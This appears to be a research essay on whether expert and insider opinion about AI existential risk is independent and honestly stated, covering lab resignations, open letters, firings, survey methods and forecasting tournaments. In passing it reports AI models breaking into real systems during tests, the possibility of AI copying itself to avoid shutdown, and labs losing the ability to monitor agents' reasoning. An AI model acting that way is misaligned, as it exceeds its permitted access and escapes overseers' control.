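*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) gives an extreme example of agreement among sources that are not independent. Kauk asked 241 language models from 33 developers AI Impacts' question about the risk of human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. Their median answer was 10.0%, and the middle 90% of answers ranged from 3.5% to 15.8%. Among the 1,321 researchers who had answered the same question, the middle 90% ranged from 0% to 70%.

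The models' 241 answers largely agree, but Kauk thinks they more likely reflect what people have written, including published polls, as modified by the companies' alignment training, than independent, well-informed judgments. The models referred to surveys, experts, forecasters or similar sources in 18% of their explanations. Letting them reason for longer barely changed their estimates, and models released since March 2026 agreed with each other more closely than older ones. If the models' errors had a correlation of 0.9, all 241 answers would provide about as much information as 1.1 independent opinions.

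Kauk can't prove where the 10% came from. It matches neither the researchers' median nor their mean for this wording, though it was their median for a narrower question in the same survey. More expensive models also gave higher estimates, from about 7% for the cheapest to 13% for the most expensive, and it isn't obvious how repeating published estimates would produce that pattern. Kauk suggests training models without those estimates and asking them again. Human forecasters can't be tested this way because they have already seen Bio Anchors or METR's graph. Anyone who asks a chatbot how likely an AI catastrophe is will probably get a figure near 10%, and may mistake it for a consensus that human experts have never reached.

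## Do people in the field say what they think?

Anyone who counts expert opinions or traces their origins has to assume that the experts state them honestly. But in AI, a public statement can affect the value of a researcher's shares, their next grant or job, and whether their colleagues take them seriously. If enough people adjust what they say, the field may seem more united than it is, or united behind a view that most of its members doubt.

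### What people stand to gain or lose

Staff at frontier labs usually own shares in their employer. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, reported in September that Anthropic was preparing to go public at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion, and that OpenAI was aiming for more than $1 trillion. Investors will pay such prices only if they expect AI to become far more capable, so employees who own shares have a reason to predict early AGI and to keep quiet about doubts that scaling will achieve it. It is harder to predict how owning shares affects what they say about danger, because a warning may lower the share price by bringing strict regulation or raise it by making the product sound powerful.

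Legal terms mostly discourage people from speaking openly. In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had asked departing staff to promise never to criticise the company, and that anyone who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo had said he gave up his equity to be free to criticise OpenAI, according to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*. After Piper's report, Sam Altman said he was embarrassed by the clause and that the company had never used it. OpenAI also released former employees from the promise. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter asking for a right to warn the public about risks, and those still at OpenAI all signed anonymously.

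According to Fortune (2024), Kokotajlo also described a "chilling effect" on colleagues who tried to publish research about the risks of AGI, and said that OpenAI's communications and lobbying staff had a growing say in what was appropriate. If he was right, the company was discouraging people from expressing fear of AGI rather than doubts about it. Confidentiality can have a similar effect unintentionally. An employee who has changed their mind because of an unreleased model cannot tell outsiders why, and may prefer to say nothing.

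Universities have traditionally discouraged predictions that AGI is near, as Nils Nilsson complained. In the AI safety community, a researcher who decided that AGI was 40 years away, or that alignment was easy, would be arguing that their own job mattered less. One who decided that alignment was hopeless would struggle to get funding for an alignment project. The most comfortable position there is probably that the danger is serious and more research would help, though many people may hold that view sincerely.

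The fear of sounding like a crank affects people even when no employer is listening. In a 2021 online discussion of AI risk, one participant said they had given unusually low probabilities of advanced AI within ten years to people who might find high ones off-putting. They had not done so deliberately, and noticed only after two such conversations.

These pressures partly cancel out, so we can't infer from them whether the field's stated dates are too early or too late. It is more useful to look at what people say when the consequences of honesty change, such as when they resign.

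### Coxon's resignation

On 8 September 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had worked on pretraining for three years, first at OpenAI and then, for the last four months, at Anthropic. TheWrap (2026) reproduces much of what he wrote. He accused both companies of racing towards superintelligence and gambling with people's lives. He said the people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all by the end ...". He added that many executives and senior researchers choose their words in the press "to sound sensible", but that he had heard the same people express fear in private.

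Coxon said that many staff at OpenAI had not fully absorbed what was at stake. Staff at Anthropic had, he said, but they believed that nobody else would act responsibly and that they therefore had to get there first. According to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, he thought the safety work at both companies was inadequate to the pressure it was under, though he did not call it fake.

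Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, responded that night. "Jacob is correct here—we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" he wrote. He added, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." He considered the risk from present models low, but was worried about superintelligence arising from AI that improves itself. A CNN report carried by Scripps News misreported his 10-year estimate as under 10%.

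Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team at Anthropic, also agreed, writing in a personal capacity. He wrote that AI developers believed their technology could cause human extinction, possibly within a few years, and that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". He said they carried on because of commercial incentives and because they thought they were racing against less responsible companies, and that many of their staff desperately wanted to slow down.

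Ghaffary reported that Coxon's posts drew more than 100 million views and that employees at several AI companies supported him. On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay calling on developers to improve AI's capabilities more slowly, though not to stop training. Hubinger endorsed it the same day, writing that "if we are to survive, we must pace the frontier" (Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic, OpenAI Insiders Insist They’ve Built Something So Dangerous* (2026)).

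### Were they hiding their fear?

Some of this looks like preference falsification, in which people hide views that would harm them if expressed. If so, one person speaking honestly should have quickly encouraged others to do the same, and two of Coxon's colleagues did so within hours.

However, they had not previously claimed that AI was safe. Amodei had already said there was a 25% chance of things going really badly. In his follow-up post, Hubinger pointed out that Anthropic had acknowledged the concern in its own risk report, and the company referred CNN to that post when asked for comment. A company that was forcing its staff to hide such fears would be unlikely to do that.

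The softening that Coxon described is mostly a matter of wording. In the same week that Hubinger wrote of AI killing all humans, an Anthropic spokesperson told Ghaffary that AI would bring "enormous benefits and unprecedented risks". Two people with the same beliefs could make these statements, but a listener would take very different messages from them. Such softening misleads the public about how worried insiders are, without anyone having to lie.

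Coxon's claim about "the people building AI" also goes beyond his evidence. If many people at OpenAI have not absorbed the stakes, they have no fear of extinction to conceal. He had been at Anthropic for only four months, and no one can check what he heard there in private.

Marks gave no figures for his claim about seniority. Senior staff may worry more because they see more. But Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly because of safety concerns, so its longest-serving staff are likely to include the people who were most worried to begin with. Comparing them with senior staff at Meta or xAI, which began differently, would help separate what people learned on the job from what they believed when they joined.

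The episode is also poor evidence of whether people hide doubts about near-term AGI. An employee who privately thinks that AGI is 30 years away has no emergency to announce, and can keep collecting a salary or leave quietly. Resignations in protest will therefore come almost entirely from people who think AI is advancing quickly, however many of their colleagues disagree. Coxon's posts are mainly evidence about whether insiders believe people can make AGI safe in time, and they suggest that some are less confident of this than their employers' press statements imply.

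### Were they advertising?

Fortune (2026) reports that some sceptics see talk of extinction as part of an effort to make AI companies' products seem all-powerful. They can point to two weeks around June 2026 when OpenAI and Anthropic both published warnings that AI was advancing faster than regulation, released their most powerful models so far and filed confidentially to sell shares, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks, then releasing bigger models*.

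This explanation fits official statements better than Coxon's. He told Axios that Anthropic's shares vest after six months and that he left two months before he would have received any (*Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, 2026). He still owned equity in OpenAI, so he was not entirely disinterested, but he had just accused OpenAI of gambling with human lives. Hall calls Hubinger's statement "a move no public relations team would have signed off on" (*AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight*, 2026). The evidence therefore suggests that both believed what they said, although they could still be wrong about the risk.

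### Were they joining a bandwagon?

Others had spoken out before Coxon. Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* (2026) described a round of warnings in February. More than a thousand lab employees signed a letter in July, and OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki published his own warning two days before Coxon resigned. Each warning made the next one easier to give, and by September a researcher who sounded alarmed would have been one of many.

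The same pattern would appear if everyone were reacting to the same alarming events. In July OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, and Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had broken into real systems in three tests that staff had mistakenly left connected to the internet. Coxon told Wired that incidents like these helped persuade him to speak out, though he said the problem was broader. Andrew Curran, an AI commentator, thought attitudes among people he knew at the labs had begun to change in June because of what they saw in internal tests, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*. That is one person's impression, but if he is right, the change came before both the staff letter and Coxon's posts.

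Security specialists outside the labs are a useful comparison because they know about the same incidents but work in a different professional circle. Artem Dinaburg of the security company Trail of Bits told Hall that these had generally been security incidents, and that better security might be a more achievable place to start. Nidhi Aggarwal of HackerOne was more worried, because 10,000 agents working together can keep probing until they find a way in. Neither treated the break-ins as a sign of approaching extinction. Their companies sell security, so they also have a professional reason to see the incidents as a security problem.

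Anthropic first said that the break-ins were more a failure of operations than of alignment. In September, after finding a fourth, it instead emphasised the models' biased reasoning and recklessness. The incidents can justify more concern about current systems, but inferring a 10% chance of extinction from them takes further assumptions about superintelligence. Safety researchers share many of those assumptions, so their agreement about extinction is weaker evidence than one would expect from their number, even if none of them adopted the view because it was popular.

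### What more than a thousand signatures mean

Reports of the July letter give different numbers of signatures because people kept signing it. Gold (2026), in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, reported more than 1,000 on 28 July, and Metz and Ghaffary, in *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt*, gave a slightly later total. The letter's website, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), showed 1,171 on 29 July. By September, Nolan reported more than 1,300 and Scripps News nearly 1,400, so the best figure for early September is between those two.

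The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI research. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet, despite the headline on Gold's report. They cited the "real risk" that AI's capabilities would accelerate beyond people's ability to understand or control them. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (thezvi), Zvi Mowshowitz admired the letter's drafting. The organisers left out the full scale of the danger and asked only for preparation, which let people with very different views sign.

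The comments some signatories added show how different those views were, which a count of signatures does not capture. Leo Gao of OpenAI compared the race to a runaway nuclear chain reaction and said that survival depended on coordination. Laura Weidinger of Google wrote that if AI was going to be as transformational as electricity, people should be intentional about introducing it.

Signing was also fairly safe, at least at some companies. Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta AI, and both OpenAI and Anthropic expressed support. An Anthropic employee who disagreed may have felt more pressure than one who agreed. Employees may also sign a letter out of loyalty as well as belief. In November 2023, 95% of OpenAI's employees signed a letter demanding that the board resign and reinstate Altman, whom the board had just dismissed. Transformer reported that four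 people known for their concerns about safety, including Kokotajlo and Jan Leike, appeared not to have signed. All four had left OpenAI by the following May.

Still, expressing concern had clearly become less risky since 2024. That year, current OpenAI staff would ask for a right to warn only if they stayed anonymous. Two years later, OpenAI's chief scientist signed a warning about losing control, though its milder wording explains some of the difference.

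John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who is now at Thinking Machines, said he signed because the letter "helps establish common knowledge" that the labs may need to coordinate. Common knowledge means that everybody knows something, knows that everybody else knows it, and so on. A thousand employees can each worry in private and assume they are unusual. Once they can read each other's names on a public list, they are much less likely to make that mistake. The letter could therefore change what people were willing to say, even if it didn't change anyone's beliefs about AI.

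### The October dismissals

On 1 October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* reports that the company began investigating after a September article described the design of its Astra model. OpenAI suspected the three of passing details of its model designs to an outside safety researcher. According to the Wall Street Journal's account in Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, security staff asked them to unlock their personal phones and found that some of them had used disappearing messages in their chats with the outside researcher. OpenAI dismissed them a week later.

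OpenAI says the three safety researchers it fired violated clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that it did not dismiss them for raising safety concerns or speaking out. The researchers deny wrongdoing and say they never received a written explanation of what they had mishandled. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR, which investigated the Hugging Face attack. He says the company told him it fired him for how he had communicated with METR, which was his job. He believes the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think (The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026)). Balesni says he removed sensitive details from material before sharing it, and that OpenAI put its near-term corporate interests ahead of safety, according to Global News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers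 in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

Outsiders cannot tell which account is right without seeing the messages. A company can have a legitimate reason to protect its designs, and it can also enforce a confidentiality rule selectively against people it finds inconvenient.

The effect of the dismissals on remaining staff matters more here than OpenAI's motive. Wang wrote that anyone who raised concerns or worked closely with outside safety groups could now expect to be dismissed next, without learning why. If colleagues believe this, they will become more cautious even if OpenAI's account is accurate. The dismissals probably did little to discourage general statements about risk, which OpenAI's leaders were making themselves. They are more likely to discourage the specific technical disclosures that would let outsiders judge whether those statements are justified.

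### The anonymous sources of November

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 24 November 2026) cites more than two dozen sources who described a widening gap between what AI can do and what people can control. Staff were debating whether to restrict future frontier models to internal use and whether to continue training new ones. Some thought they could fix the problem, while others wanted training to stop. Some feared that executives would put profit before safety. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models* summarises Mills's report.

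OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that it might hold back even when doing so was costly.

These sources went further than the July letter, whose signatories had asked only for the means to slow down. They may have spoken more frankly because nobody could identify them. But the most worried employees may also be the most likely to talk to a reporter, or opinion may have hardened over four months. Two dozen people are a tiny share of the staff of two large companies, and nobody outside Axios knows how it found them. The report is good evidence that a group of insiders wants training to stop, but not of how large that group is.

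*Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought* (Perrigo, 2024) had already described a government-commissioned report in which workers at leading AI companies expressed significant concerns about safety. Like Axios's coverage, the report is evidence that concern existed inside the labs, but a survey would be needed to show how common it was.

### Do anonymous answers differ from named ones?

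In 2021 Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, surveyed people working on long-term AI risk, partly to test whether specialists gave lower estimates of the risk in public than they believed. He suspected they did, to avoid seeming strange. Respondents answered anonymously, and before publishing the results he invited readers of *Predict responses to the "existential risk from AI" survey* to guess them.

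The results seemed at first to support him. A researcher who kept a database of about 15 earlier estimates found that the survey's figures were roughly the fourth highest. But the researcher also pointed out that three other anonymous surveys had produced noticeably lower figures. If anonymity let people admit fears they otherwise hid, those figures should have been high as well.

Differences in who answered probably explain more. In Bensinger's survey, five of the 27 people who named an employer worked at MIRI, where the average estimate of the risk from AI not doing what its makers intended was 80%. One of the surveys with lower estimates had 75 respondents, and only one of the 43 who named an employer was from MIRI. Leaving out MIRI's staff and everyone who named no employer reduces Bensinger's average from 40% to 28%. The remaining difference could come from the wording of the questions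 or from chance. Although anonymity protects respondents from punishment, Bensinger acknowledged that they may still have wanted to please him, since they knew he thought the risk was high.

Another rough comparison is between Hubinger's signed estimate and AI Impacts' December 2024 survey, whose respondents did not have to defend their answers in public. About half of them also gave a figure of at least 10%, so his estimate is close to what many researchers outside the labs had already said. His is somewhat more alarming because it covers only ten years, while theirs had no time limit. Neither comparison reveals much hidden fear, and nobody seems to have made a similar comparison to look for hidden doubts about near-term AGI.

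### What safety researchers think their colleagues believe

People can also misjudge a consensus even when everyone is honest. AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* reports the most direct evidence on this. In 2024 the company surveyed about 125 alignment researchers and, separately, about 250 people active in effective altruism. Respondents rated how far they agreed with statements such as "I expect there will be AGI in the next five years", and then how far they thought their community as a whole agreed.

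| Group | Subject | What respondents predicted | What respondents said |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment researchers | AGI within five years | Most colleagues expect it | Most did not expect it |
| Alignment researchers | Significant progress on alignment before AGI | Colleagues are not very hopeful | They were more hopeful than predicted |
| Alignment researchers | Whether safety work and making AI more capable are compatible | Colleagues think they conflict | Most thought they were compatible |
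| Effective altruists | How promising work on AI and other existential risks is (out of 5) | 4.43 | 3.84 |
| Effective altruists | Whether the movement's shift towards the long-term future was good | Over 40% agree | About 25% agreed |

The result on AGI dates is a clear case of pluralistic ignorance. A newcomer in 2024 who adopted the community's apparent timeline would have held a view that most members rejected. As critics of the community would expect, people with short timelines seemed more typical than they were.

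AE Studio noticed a possible reason in the answers from effective altruists. Their predictions of members' opinions matched where the movement's money goes better than what members actually thought, so they may have mistaken the priorities of a few large funders for the community's. But alignment researchers predicted their colleagues' favourite research directions very accurately. They could see which projects people chose to work on, whereas private beliefs about when AGI will arrive are much harder to observe.

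The results on alignment are harder to interpret. Respondents were more hopeful about progress than they expected one another to be. But they thought current research was not on track to solve alignment before AGI, and more than 60% supported pausing or greatly slowing AI development. These answers are consistent if "significant progress" means something well short of a solution. The survey provides no evidence that most respondents privately think the problem is nearly solved.

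AE Studio recruited nearly all respondents through posts on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum. If people with short timelines were too busy to answer, the respondents may have judged the whole community's views correctly but not been typical of it. One commenter suspected that the respondents were junior and not very involved. AE Studio replied that about 80% of the alignment researchers had funding for their work and about 75% had done it for more than a year. The sample is therefore relevant, but it may not be representative.

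The survey is also more than two years old, and opinion about AGI has changed a lot since. CaML, a research group, has been polling the alignment community because people it spoke to had very different impressions of what the community's members think. It plans to compare the answers of a selected panel with those of the wider community.

### How a survey could detect hidden opinions

People who answer direct questions, even anonymously, have to trust that nobody will identify them. At a small company, a job title and a start date may be enough to identify someone. Social scientists have developed methods that make honesty safer or more rewarding.

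In a list experiment, respondents say how many statements they agree with, but not which ones. Suppose 1,000 employees of a frontier lab take part. A random half see four harmless statements, such as "I cycle to work", and agree with 1.9 of them on average. The other half see the same four and a sensitive fifth, "I doubt that AGI will arrive within ten years", and agree with 2.2 on average. Chance aside, both halves should agree with the harmless statements equally often, so the extra 0.3 comes from the fifth statement, which means about 30% of employees hold the doubt. If only 18% admit to it when asked directly, about 12% are hiding it. Nobody can tell from the list experiment whether a particular employee holds the doubt, unless that employee agrees with all five statements or none.

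The method needs a lot of people because the harmless statements add noise. If individual counts typically differ from the average by about one, the margin of error in this example is around 12 percentage points. The true figure could be between 18% and 42%, so perhaps nobody is hiding anything. Reducing the margin to five points would take about 6,000 people, more than the 4,260 researchers whom O'Donovan and colleagues surveyed. A list experiment could work across the whole field, but modest concealment at one lab would be hard to detect.

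In 2004, the psychologist Drazen Prelec proposed a different method, the Bayesian truth serum. Each person gives an answer and predicts how common every answer will be. People earn points for giving an answer that turns out to be more common than the group predicted, and for predicting accurately. If 60% of the lab's staff say they doubt near-term AGI, but the average prediction was 40%, the doubters score the natural logarithm of 60/40, or about 0.41, for their answer, and the believers score about −0.41.

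This rewards honesty because people tend to treat their own opinion as a clue to what others think. A doubter usually expects more doubters than a believer does. The average prediction of the share of doubters includes the believers' lower guesses, so a doubter expects it to be too low and "doubt" to score well. A believer has the same reason to answer "believe". The method works without anyone knowing the right answer, so it suits forecasts that no one can check yet.

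Leslie John, George Loewenstein and Prelec used the method in 2012 to ask more than 2,000 psychologists about questionable research practices. They told some respondents that honest answers would increase a donation to a charity of their choice. In that group 1.7% admitted to falsifying data, compared with 0.6% of the others. But a small donation may not be enough to persuade someone who thinks they could lose their job and shares worth millions by answering honestly.

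AI Impacts, AAAI and Field all asked AI researchers for their views directly. AE Studio came closest to using the truth serum, because it collected both opinions and predictions. But it donated the same $40 for every eligible respondent, however they answered. It also published the anonymised answers, so anyone can calculate which opinions were more common than people predicted. One such opinion was that AGI would not arrive within five years.

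## What happens when people who disagree argue it out?

Suppose two researchers, Maria and Tom, both start out giving AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2035. Maria then sees evidence that is four times as likely if AGI arrives by then, and Tom sees different evidence that is four times as likely if it doesn't. Maria now says 80% and Tom says 20%. If they show each other what they have seen, the evidence cancels out and both should return to 50%. So a disagreement that comes from unshared evidence should shrink when people argue. But if Maria says 80% because everyone at her lab does, Tom's evidence will probably make little difference to her.

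In theory, people who disagree would not need to exchange their evidence to reach agreement. Robert Aumann proved that rational people who know each other's probabilities, and know each other to be rational, must agree if they started from the same priors (their beliefs before seeing any evidence). *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* describes this result and warns that the assumption of identical priors is problematic.

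Without that assumption, honest argument can even widen a disagreement. Suppose one person puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at 0.1% and another puts it at 25%, and both hear an argument that they think should double the odds. The first moves to 0.2% and the second to 40%, so they end up further apart in percentage points even though both responded as they should. A failure to converge is therefore weak evidence that people are defending a group's position. A failure to change their estimates at all is stronger evidence.

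Convergence can also mislead, because a table of answers before and after a discussion looks the same whether people were persuaded by the arguments, deferred to others or conformed.

### Seeing other people's answers

Laboratory experiments can separate agreement from accuracy because the questions have known answers. Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011), in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, recruited 144 students in Zurich to estimate quantities such as the length of the Swiss-Italian border. The students worked in groups of 12, in separate cubicles, and answered each question five times. Depending on the question, they saw none of the others' answers, the group's average, or everyone's answers. Their pay depended only on how close they came to the truth, so nobody gained by conforming.

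Seeing other people's answers made estimates much more alike but did not significantly improve the group's combined estimate. The truth also tended to end up nearer the edge of the range of answers, and people became more confident.

For example, suppose the right answer is 100 and two people guess 60 and 100. After seeing each other's guesses, both say 80. The average is still 80, and the right answer now lies outside the range of guesses. But the guesses are individually more accurate on average, since their average squared error has fallen from 800 to 400. It was sensible for the two people to learn from each other, but an outsider who sees them agree on 80 will trust that number more than they should.

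Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017), in *Network dynamics of social influence in the wisdom of crowds*, found that influence can also make a group more accurate. Their participants estimated quantities online, such as the calories in food, and revised their answers after seeing those of the people they were connected to. In decentralised networks, where everyone had the same number of connections, the average estimate improved. This can happen if people with worse guesses revise more. Suppose the truth is 100 and three people guess 90, 110 and 190, so the average is 130. If only the third person revises, moving halfway to the average, their guess becomes 160 and the new average is 120.

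Becker (2018), in *The Network Dynamics Of Social Influence In The Wisdom Of Crowds*, explains that in centralised networks, where a few people have far more influence than the rest, the group's accuracy depends on whether those few are right.

The shape of the network can't be the whole explanation, because the Zurich students who saw everyone's answers were also in a decentralised network. Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 people and found that the effect of social influence depends on the network and the starting estimates together. *Effects of Social Influence on the Wisdom of Crowds* (2012) had similarly concluded from a mathematical model that influence can't be called good or bad in general, because the result depends on how diverse and accurate the group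 was to begin with.

The AI safety community looked fairly centralised in 2022, when many of its members relied on Ajeya Cotra's timeline. By Becker's account, much then depended on how accurate her estimate was. But people in these experiments saw only numbers, whereas people who debate AI also hear reasons.

### Two long arguments about AI risk

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022 with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts in subjects such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. The participants forecast alone, then in teams of only superforecasters or only experts, then in mixed teams, and finally after reading another team's arguments. They could win money for accuracy, for persuasive explanations, and for predicting what other participants would say.

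The arguments had little effect. In the final forecasts, the median superforecaster put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38%, and the median AI expert put it at about 3%. The two groups were further apart on AI than on any other risk. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that few minds changed, even among the most active participants. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) concludes that neither side materially moved the other.

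They also disagreed about timelines, but less dramatically. Asked when a single AI system would pass four tests, including a two-hour conversation in which judges try to tell it from a human, the median superforecaster said 2060 and the median expert said 2046. Superforecasters gave a 20.5% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2050 that AGI existed. Experts gave a 45.5% chance, though no more than 15 of them answered.

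Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the timeline forecasts with the institute, also summarises the arguments the teams recorded. One team cited Cotra and Metaculus as reasons to expect AGI sooner, and thought it might be wise to "defer somewhat" to people who had studied the question for so long. So the superforecasters were not fully independent of the AI safety community, which makes them a weaker outside check than they seem. But their dates stayed later than the experts', so they did not just copy the community's views.

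In April and May 2023 the institute tried again with fewer people and more time. It recruited 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and gave them eight weeks to read, debate and hold video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours and the median concerned participant spent 31. Both groups forecast the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

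The Forecasting Research Institute reported in March 2024 that the concerned group's median fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The sceptics raised their odds by a fifth, but would have had to raise them about 250-fold to reach even the concerned group's final figure. Some of the concerned group's movement had nothing to do with the sceptics, since three of the six who lowered their estimates attributed the change to the growing attention to AI risk after GPT-4's release.

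The groups agreed about much more than those numbers suggest.

| Question | Sceptics' median | Concerned group's median |
|---|---|---|
| AI better than humans in over 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Severe harm from AI within 1,000 years (such as extinction, a halved population or very low wellbeing) | 30% | 40% |
| More than 60% of people dying within five years, before 2100 | 1% | 32% |
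| Year when AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

Both sides expected AI far more capable than today's within the century, but they disagreed about what would follow. Sceptics expected a long tail of tasks that still needed people, slow progress in robotics and limits on how widely society would deploy the technology. They also thought killing every human would remain difficult for an advanced AI. Some objected to being called unconcerned, and one said a 1% risk was high.

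### Why so few people changed their minds

Misunderstanding explains little of the gap in the second project, because each group could summarise the other's arguments well. Different expectations about the next few years also explain little of it. The participants looked for cruxes, meaning questions whose answers by 2030 would change their minds about 2100. One of the best was whether METR or a similar organisation would find that AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown. The institute calculated that learning the answer would, on average, narrow a typical gap of 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. A single question could hardly narrow the gap much more, because people who expected the answer to bring them together would already disagree less.

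This crux also reflects a disagreement about evidence. The sceptics distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps but said that real demonstrations of dangerous abilities would shift their views. The concerned group gave theory more weight. Its starting assumption was that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often been fatal for others, while the sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly. More discussion of the same facts will not necessarily reconcile these priors.

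Karger and colleagues suggest a less flattering explanation for the tournament's results, which is that people who expect no embarrassing feedback for decades may look only for evidence that supports their view. In line with this, the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years, and they overestimated other people's long-range forecasts.

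Neither finding is conclusive. People with different priors would also agree about the near future, where there is plenty of evidence, and disagree about 2100. Honest people tend to overestimate how many others share their view, a tendency the Bayesian truth serum relies on.

The tournament was a poor setting for argument. Participants who later described it online complained of anonymous usernames, hastily written notes and replies that took more than a week. One suspected that strong team identities had encouraged "tribal stubbornness". About half of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of superforecasters. Around 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of superforecasters, so the disagreement between the two groups was partly a disagreement between communities.

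The 2023 project had better conditions, but its participants were harder to persuade. The institute chose them because they disagreed strongly, and Open Philanthropy, which paid for the work, referred some of the concerned group. Failing to persuade people picked for their scepticism is weaker evidence against an argument than failing to persuade superforecasters in general. One of the sceptics replied that the result is still informative, because the sceptics could have started with low estimates and raised them by a few points as they found holes in their early thinking, but didn't.

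There was also direct evidence of social influence. For both groups, one of the most informative cruxes was whether their own peers would change their minds by 2030. The institute thinks this is mainly because a trusted colleague's change of mind would signal surprising news. It is reasonable for each person to take that signal seriously, but if everyone in a group waits for the others, the group can hold the same view for a long time and then change it suddenly.

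Debates outside AI also produce small shifts in belief. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* asked scientists who had worked with their intellectual opponents whether anyone's beliefs had changed. About 34% reported a change, 24% reported none and 41% gave more complicated answers, often that each theory had become more precise. Yet evidence can change some beliefs that seem entrenched. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* describes earlier work in which a conversation with an AI, tailored to a believer's own reasons, substantially and durably weakened belief in a conspiracy theory. Conspiracy theories usually make claims about the past that someone can check, whereas a forecast for 2100 gives an opponent much less to correct.

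### An audience that did move

In March 2026 Nate Soares of MIRI gave a talk at Harvard based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He spoke for about 13 minutes, discussed objections with the physicist Greg Kestin for 35 and then took questions. About 180 people came, and 89 answered an anonymous survey before and after the event. The survey asked for the probability that AI would cause extinction or similarly severe disempowerment if companies developed it largely unimpeded.

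*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that the median answer rose from 50% to 70%, which are the midpoints of the 40–60% and 60–80% ranges. The choice of ranges exaggerates the change. The mean rose by only about six points, to 56.9%, and 61% of people did not change their answer. Of the 35 who did, 29 gave a higher one.

| Prior familiarity with the arguments | People | Moved up | Moved down | Mean change (percentage points) |
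|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Self-described expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

We would expect this pattern if people were responding to evidence, because newcomers are less likely to have heard the arguments before. But newcomers are also the most likely to defer to a confident speaker, and they gained the most confidence in their own answers. The fall among experts comes from only two people. Without a similar event where a sceptic gave the talk, we can't tell whether the audience was responding to the arguments or deferring to the speaker.

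The audience was also far from typical before Soares spoke. Its median was 50%, compared with 5% among AI researchers in 2023, although the mention of unimpeded development probably raised it somewhat. Before the talk, 93% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In earlier surveys, 70% of US voters (2023) and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates (2024) agreed with the same statement.

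Because people chose to attend the talk, the final 70% is useless as a measure of informed opinion. The six-point rise is also limited evidence, since those people may be unusually open to the talk's message. Anyone who disliked the talk could leave before the second survey, and 40 people answered only the first. Soares co-wrote both the study and the book, so it would help if someone with no stake in either repeated the study.

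### Agreement after three rounds

The Delphi method is meant to let experts learn from each other without pressure from status or the group. They answer anonymously, see a summary of everyone's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own answers. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) used this method with 272 experts from 37 countries, 214 of whom completed all three rounds between September and November 2025. The experts rated 24 AI risks, who was vulnerable to them and who was responsible for dealing with them.

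For vulnerability and responsibility, the researchers declared a consensus when more than 60% of experts chose the median rating and at least 90% were within one point of it. By this rule, the experts reached consensus on 81% of the ratings of groups as "extremely vulnerable" but only 14% of the "moderately vulnerable" ratings. The scale may explain part of that difference, because everyone who thinks a group is very vulnerable has to choose the same top score, however strong their view.

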